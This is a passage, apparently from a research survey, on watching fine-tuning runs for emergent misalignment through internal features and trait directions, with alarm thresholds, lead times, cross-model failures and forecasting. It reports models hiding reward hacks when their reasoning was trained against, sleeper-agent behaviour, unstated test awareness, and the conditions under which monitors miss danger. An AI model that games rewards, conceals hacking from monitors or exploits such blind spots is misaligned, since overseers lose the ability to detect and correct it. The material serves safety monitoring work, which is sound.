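Testing one feature at a time can also fail because features interact. Suppose that A and B are the only two features involved in a behaviour:

| How the behaviour arises | Add A alone to the original model | Remove A alone from the changed model |
|---|---|---|
| A is enough and B is irrelevant | Behaviour appears | Behaviour stops |
| Either A or B is enough | Behaviour appears | Behaviour continues |
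| Both A and B are needed | Nothing happens | Behaviour stops |

A search that only adds features, like the first stage of Wang and colleagues', would miss the case in the last row, and one that only removes features would miss the case in the middle row. Attribution can also fail in the middle row, because a small change in A makes no difference if B is enough by itself.

Real models show signs of such interactions. Wang and colleagues measured how much each fine-tuned model misbehaved in several categories, and no model's pattern matched the effect of any single feature. Removing one feature also failed to eliminate the sleeper agent's planted behaviour, but removing ten similar ones succeeded. Anthropic used another model to interpret Claude Opus 4.6's activations and estimate how often they reflected an unstated awareness of being tested. Suppressing a single direction lowered the rate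 substantially but left it fairly high. If suppressing one direction doesn't change a model's behaviour, that is therefore only weak evidence that the concept has no effect.

Testing every group of features would take too many tests, since 200 features make 19,900 pairs alone. Searching by halves would take far fewer. The team could remove all 200 features and, if the behaviour stops, restore each half in turn while the other stays removed. If either half brings the behaviour back, the team can divide that half again. If neither does, the behaviour needs features from both halves, and the team can search one half while keeping the other restored. When a single feature is enough to produce the behaviour, about eight rounds will find it.

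Removing many features at once does more general damage than removing one, so the random control must match the size of the group. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls for a control of matched rank. For example, removing or adding a ten-dimensional subspace should be compared with doing the same to a random ten-dimensional one. The paper finds its persona subspace before any misaligned model exists, so the subspace can't simply describe damage already done. It also criticises an earlier study for relying on cosine similarity between successive checkpoints without a baseline or a controlled intervention.

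## Setting an alarm and measuring how early it sounds

Once a team knows which features drive a behaviour, it can watch them during the next training run and sound an alarm if one changes too much. It has to choose which features to watch, how large a change should count, how often to save a checkpoint, and what to do when the alarm sounds. A good alarm is usually right and leaves time to act. The standard measure of that time is the lead time:

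$$\text{lead time} = T_{\text{danger}} - T_{\text{alarm}}$$

Here $T_{\text{danger}}$ is the step of the first checkpoint that fails a behavioural test, and $T_{\text{alarm}}$ is the step of the first checkpoint that sets off the alarm. A positive lead time means the alarm came first.

### Watching a few features or all of them

The team could keep a short watch list of features that steering has already linked to bad behaviour, such as the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. It could also test every feature in the dictionary at every checkpoint, which might catch something nobody had foreseen. The trouble with the second option is the number of tests. Suppose that one test of one feature at one checkpoint gives a false alarm once in 10,000 times. Over a run with 100 checkpoints, the expected numbers of false alarms for a full dictionary and for a list of 20 features are

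$$16{,}384 \times 100 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 164, \qquad 20 \times 100 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.2$$

A team searching the full dictionary would average more than one false alarm per checkpoint, while a team using the short list would average about one every five runs. These averages hold even if features change together, but the false alarms would then come in bursts. For example, when Kutsyk and colleagues applied a Gemma dictionary to a fine-tuned model, nearly 7,900 silent features became faintly active at once.

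For emergent misalignment, a short list of features may well be enough. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the behaviour to a "carrier" that was in the model before the harmful fine-tuning. With the carrier removed from the activations, the rate of broad misalignment was 0.0% over 2,100 responses. The rate was also 0.0% with only part of the carrier removed, the part at right angles to the direction for the model's default assistant persona. This suggests that the carrier doesn't only measure how far the model has moved away from being an assistant, although its cosine with the assistant direction is 0.565.

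This supports a watch list for one well-studied problem, but a list made for emergent misalignment, for example, might not detect a model learning to exploit flaws in its grading. A reasonable compromise is to let only changes in the watch-list features interrupt the run, and to have somebody periodically read through the largest changes in the rest of the dictionary. False alarms from the rest of the dictionary then take some reading time but don't stop the training.

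### Choosing a threshold and a spacing

To set a threshold, the team needs to know how much each feature changes in harmless runs. If $\mu_j(t)$ and $\sigma_j(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$'s average activity at step $t$ of those runs, the alarm could sound when

$$\frac{\bar{a}_j(t) - \mu_j(t)}{\sigma_j(t)} > c$$

The measurements from harmless runs should come from the same training step as the checkpoint being tested, because features often change fastest at the start of fine-tuning, whatever the data. With a fixed limit for the whole run, the alarm would sound too easily at the start or too rarely later.

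If harmless changes follow a bell curve, $c = 3.7$ gives the false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Raising $c$ by only about 40%, to 5.2, would reduce false alarms for the full dictionary to 0.2 per run, the same as for the short list. An open search could therefore still catch a feature that changes a lot. The bell curve is an optimistic assumption, though, because a usually inactive feature can jump. The team also couldn't check the assumption with ten harmless runs, which give only ten measurements of each feature at each step.

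Another option is to wait until a feature passes the threshold at two checkpoints in a row. If false alarms were independent from one checkpoint to the next, this would reduce the 164 false alarms to about 0.02. Many would not be independent, because a frozen dictionary that has stopped fitting at one checkpoint probably won't fit at the next either. Waiting also shortens the warning by one checkpoint interval.

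The spacing of checkpoints limits how early any alarm can sound. With a checkpoint every $s$ steps, a change goes unseen for $s/2$ steps on average, plus the time needed to analyse the checkpoint. Spacing also makes lead time less precise to measure. If an internal signal changes at step 23 and the behaviour at step 28, a team that saves every 10 steps sees both at step 30 and records a lead of zero instead of five steps.

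### A monitor with seven fixed directions

The best-tested monitor of this kind comes from Nghiem and colleagues (June 2026, later revised). It tracks seven directions, fixed before fine-tuning, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. It reuses these directions throughout, so it doesn't have to match features between checkpoints.

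For each trait they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, one prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests and another told it to ignore safety and ethics. They paired every prompt with 30 questions and recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

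$$d_t = \frac{\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-} \rVert}$$

At each checkpoint $k$, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations to get $\bar{h}^{(k)}$, and measured how far this average had moved along each trait direction since the start:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\big) \cdot d_t$$

They divided the seven numbers by the length of the starting average, then gave them to a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicts the misalignment rate, and the alarm sounds if the prediction is above 6%.

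To get the true rate, they asked the model 72 open-ended questions at the same checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. With so few questions, four or five misaligned answers are enough to cross that threshold, so a single answer can change which checkpoint in a run is the first to count as dangerous.

The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small additions to them. Each run went through 1,000 examples twice and had 13 checkpoints, one every 10 steps. They trained the forests on runs with four datasets (insecure code, compliance with harmful requests, bad medical advice and ordinary maths) and tested them on runs with three others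 (risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations). With three seeds for each combination of model and dataset, the test had 36 runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). The table compares it with other signals on the same checkpoints. AUROC is the chance that a signal gives a random dangerous checkpoint a higher score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

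| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Main axis of movement among the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total distance the average activation moved | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE with 256 features, linear model | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
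| SAE with 256 features, boosted trees | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of directions matters. Seven directions for traits unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. Using several directions also helps. Most of the movement is along one axis, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. But two Llama runs ended at almost the same point on that axis with misalignment rates of 4.0% and 29.2%.

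The test was easier than the term "held-out" suggests, because the wrong professional advice included medical advice and the forests had already been trained on bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the training data and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. In another test, they trained the forests without any harmful advice. The monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the training data included stories endorsing reckless sports. Removing those stories raised the miss rate to 68.0% and left the Qwen and Gemma forests with no dangerous checkpoints to train on. The monitor therefore needs examples of misaligned models to learn from, although they don't have to come from the same subject.

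A matched control provides more convincing evidence. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write safety-conscious answers to the prompts in the reckless-sports data, then fine-tuned every model on both versions. The safe version moved Llama's activations 72% as far along the trait directions as the dangerous version did, but no model became misaligned after training on it. The monitor, which was trained on neither version, missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. It was weakest on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

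### How much warning it gave

In the main test, 24 of the 36 runs became dangerous. In 4 of these, the alarm sounded before the behavioural test turned positive; in 16, it sounded at the same checkpoint; and in the other 4, it sounded afterwards. The lead time averaged 0.4 steps, with a median of 0 and a range from −10 to +20.

Since checkpoints were 10 steps apart, these figures are enough to work out every lead time:

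| Lead time in steps | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 4 | 16 | 3 | 1 |

The spacing makes each of these values less precise but shouldn't bias the average much, because it delays the alarm and the behavioural test by about the same amount. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the average lead is roughly −2.4 to +3.2 steps, and even the upper end is a very short lead. The length of the longer runs suggests that each step used about 16 examples, so the average lead of 0.4 steps is about six training examples. The lead was longer for Llama on risky financial advice, averaging 10 steps over three runs.

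Nghiem and colleagues say the monitor is mainly a way to screen checkpoints with little compute and doesn't give consistent advance warning. This may be partly because they trained the forest to predict the misalignment rate at the *current* checkpoint, so a perfect forest would sound the alarm exactly when the rate crossed 6%. A team that wants earlier warning could train it to predict the rate two or three checkpoints later. It could also lower the alarm's threshold while keeping the definition of danger at 6%. Both changes would probably cause more false alarms, and neither can work unless the activations contain some sign of what is coming.

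All five false positives came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were early alarms more than mistakes. The 12 runs that stayed safe produced no false alarms, but they all used the number sequences, which barely moved the models' activations, so they were easy to recognise as harmless. Even if they were typical of harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one run in five.

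### Persona vectors and the weak SAE baseline

The persona vector in the comparison comes from Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), who used such vectors to monitor, predict and reduce changes of character during fine-tuning. A persona vector is also a difference between two averages, but it uses activations from the model's answers instead of the last token of the prompt. To rebuild the "evil" vector, Nghiem and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses with each model, kept the pairs that were coherent and showed the trait, and took the difference between the average activations for the evil and helpful responses.

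Their version of the persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Replacing the linear model with a random forest lowered the false alarms to 8.4% but raised the misses to 14.7%. A single direction therefore contains much of the signal, but several directions are better at distinguishing misalignment from other changes. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because they measured the persona vector on 20 prompts and the traits on 115. They also tested it as a detector of one behaviour, which is only part of what Chen and colleagues designed persona vectors to do.

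The poor results for SAE features are less informative than they look. The SAE had only 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 entries, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 features for GPT-2's 768-entry activations. Training took a few seconds on a small sample of activations from the original model. An SAE that small probably has no separate feature for a villainous persona.

They also encoded the average activation over all 115 prompts, when the usual method is to encode each prompt and then average the features. The order matters because an SAE sets negative values to zero. Suppose that a feature's encoder gives 5 on one prompt and −1 on each of the other 114. Encoding each prompt first gives an average of $5/115 \approx 0.04$, so the feature is visible. Encoding the average gives

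$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{5 - 114}{115}\right) = 0$$

and the feature disappears. Rare features are the main reason to use an SAE, and this procedure hides them.

Even so, the SAE ranked checkpoints quite well. With boosted trees, its AUROC was 0.975, close to the trait monitor's 0.989. It still missed 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints, but much of the problem was therefore the threshold, and a lower one would have caught more. A fairer test would use a full-sized dictionary, encode each prompt separately and track a few features that steering had confirmed.

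### Where the monitor failed

Nghiem and colleagues also tested the monitor under conditions that differed from those in its training. The last column shows the results after they adjusted it to the new conditions.

| New condition | Missed, without adjustment | Safe flagged, without adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning of all weights | 21.7% | 0% | 8.9% missed, 2.6% flagged |
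| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 0% | 16.4% missed, 0% flagged |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 7.4% | 0% missed, 5.9% flagged |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% | At a 22% threshold, 21% missed and 10% flagged |

The activations reached their full shift within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, compared with about 60 steps under LoRA. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.931), but its predictions were too low for the 6% threshold. The figure for the adjusted threshold overstates the monitor's performance, because that threshold was chosen using the correct answers for the test runs.

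A forest trained on the four smaller models was first tested on the two larger ones. It worked on Phi-4 and failed completely on Qwen 14B, although one of the four smaller models was also a Qwen. A team can't tell in advance which result it will get, so it should recalibrate the monitor for every new model. That means fine-tuning the model on harmful data several times, just to produce misaligned checkpoints for the monitor to learn from.

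The monitor failed on misaligned starting models because it measures movement away from the starting point, and a model that starts out misaligned can stay misaligned without moving. Recalibrating the monitor at the usual 6% threshold wouldn't have helped, because the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint at nearby thresholds. A monitor that tracks changes therefore needs a separate check that the starting model is aligned.

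Long runs caused a different problem, false alarms. After 626 steps of harmless training on general instructions, the activations had moved so far that an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding the step number to the main axis and training the alarm on another long harmless run reduced the false alarm rate to 2.8% for Gemma and zero for the other three models. The alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint on long runs of risky financial advice. An alarm that combined all seven traits with the step number flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints, so more inputs can make an alarm less reliable when conditions change.

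### How often an alarm would be right

Nearly half of the checkpoints in the main test were dangerous, which made almost every alarm correct. In ordinary training, dangerous checkpoints should be much rarer. If 1% are dangerous and the error rates stay the same, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.982}{0.01 \times 0.982 + 0.99 \times 0.020} \approx 0.33$$

or about one in three. The answer depends heavily on how common danger is:

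| Share of checkpoints that are dangerous | Correct alarms per 10,000 checkpoints | False alarms per 10,000 checkpoints | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 982 | 180 | 85% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

The share of correct alarms also depends on the false-alarm rate, whose 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 4.4%. With 1% of checkpoints dangerous, that share could be from 18% to 71%. The calculation may be too pessimistic because the 2.0% rate comes entirely from runs that were about to become dangerous, or too optimistic because real training varies far more than these experiments did. For the persona vector with its linear model, only about one alarm in 27 would be correct.

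An alarm that is right one time in three can still be useful if responding to it takes little effort. If 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, the monitor would flag about 296 in every 10,000. A team that ran its behavioural tests only on the flagged checkpoints would do 3% of the testing and still catch 98% of the dangerous ones. But if every alarm stopped the training run, two out of three stops would be unnecessary.

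### How suddenly misalignment appears

The short lead times may partly reflect how quickly emergent misalignment develops. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Turner and colleagues, who used rank-1 LoRA and found that models of several families and sizes learned the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. If the internal and behavioural changes both fall within that window, monitoring the direction can't give more warning than the window's width.

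Other signals may come earlier. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, who found that behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data is pushing on the weights. Training software often records this number anyway, so monitoring it would take almost no extra work. But a peak shows only that the model is changing quickly, and harmless runs can have peaks too. A team could save checkpoints more often when the gradient norm peaks, and use other signals to judge whether the change is dangerous.

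*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also cites Arnold and Lörch's finding that changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour during fine-tuning. Alignment worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A watch list of style and persona features might therefore give more warning than one of harmful-content features, although harmless fine-tuning also changes style.

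*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also examines timing in large models fine-tuned on insecure code, by finding the last checkpoint at which a model's alignment was not statistically significantly worse than that of a copy trained on secure code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed almost unchanged until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. By that step the model had learned 93.3% of the insecure-coding task in one run and all of it in another. The last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 across seven runs. Even for a single model, Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with another, so a team can't assume that the danger point in one run will be the same in the next.

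Step numbers from different studies aren't directly comparable. The DeepSeek runs used 128 examples per step, so step 8 came after 1,024 examples, while Nghiem and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 160 examples. A team that saved its first DeepSeek checkpoint after 2,000 examples would have had no safe version to return to except the original model. It makes sense to plan checkpoint spacing in examples rather than steps, and to save most often at the start.

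### Forecasting before training begins

The longest possible lead time would come from an alarm that sounds before the first training step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, published in March 2026, tried to forecast which SAE features fine-tuning would change. They relied on a likeness between fine-tuning and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They put a couple of worked answers from the training data into the prompt of the untrained model and ranked its features by how much they changed:

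$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(z_j(x) - z_j(\text{examples},\, x)\big)^2\Big]$$

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 maths problems and ranked the features again, this time by how much they had actually changed. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also in the forecast's top 100. The overlap was 62 for a coding dataset and 57 for health conversations. Two random lists of 100 from the 28,672 features would share fewer than one on average, so the forecast is much better than chance. Some of the overlap could come from very active features that change a lot under almost any fine-tuning. Comparing the maths forecast with the actual changes after training on code would show how much of the overlap these features explain.

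Zhang and colleagues used the forecast to predict how much accuracy would change in other subjects, and the predictions correlated with the real changes at above 0.7. They tested only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The forecast gives the size of a change but not its direction. It was much less accurate for reinforcement learning, where the team has no model answers to put in the prompt.

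Nobody has shown that this forecast works for misalignment, but a team could try it with little effort by checking whether samples of its training data activate any feature on its watch list. One result suggests that the forecast would miss insecure code, the best-known case. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study in which harmful medical or security examples in the prompt made models misaligned 2–17% of the time, while insecure code in the prompt never did. If insecure code has no such effect until the model trains on it, the forecast may show nothing unusual. Changes that the forecast misses are also too common to serve as an alarm, since the maths forecast missed 43 of the top 100 features even in ordinary fine-tuning.

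*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tries to predict misalignment directly. It measures a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning, along 150 directions from randomly chosen activations, and fits a linear model to predict how well aligned the answers will be after fine-tuning. The paper also notes that some questions draw out much more misalignment than others, and knowing which ones would help a team choose its behavioural tests. The team would still need checkpoints, because this forecast doesn't give the step at which the model will change. Checkpoints are also needed in pre-training, where most of the features that Stecher and colleagues' classifier rated most likely to persist did not persist.

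### What an alarm should trigger

Because many alarms will be false, the first response should take little effort and be easy to reverse. The team can keep the current checkpoint, save the next ones more often and run the behavioural tests it would otherwise have skipped. If the tests find the behaviour, the team can pause the run and go back to an earlier checkpoint. If they don't but the alarm continues, the team can steer with the feature or ablate it to see whether behaviour changes, and read the training data that activates the feature most.

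Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint may sacrifice little of what the model has learned about the task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the last safe checkpoints had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared. The lowest figure was 75%. When a rollback loses this little, an alarm that sounds as the behaviour appears, or slightly after, is still useful, provided the team has kept enough earlier checkpoints.

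An earlier checkpoint may still be misaligned, however. In the paper's tests with adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version. Qwen had changed before the ordinary tests could detect it. The team should test the checkpoint it returns to with harder prompts and compare its features with those of the original model.

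The team should also avoid training the model to keep the alarm quiet: in a small training run that Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, training applied directly to the model's written reasoning reduced talk of hacking by 61% while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Restarting a run with new data or settings until the alarm stays silent is a milder version of the same mistake. If a monitor misses one dangerous run in 50 and the team tries ten dangerous versions, the chance that at least one gets through is

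$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

and that is the version the team would keep. Holding back a second set of tests, which nobody uses to choose between versions, would give some protection against this.
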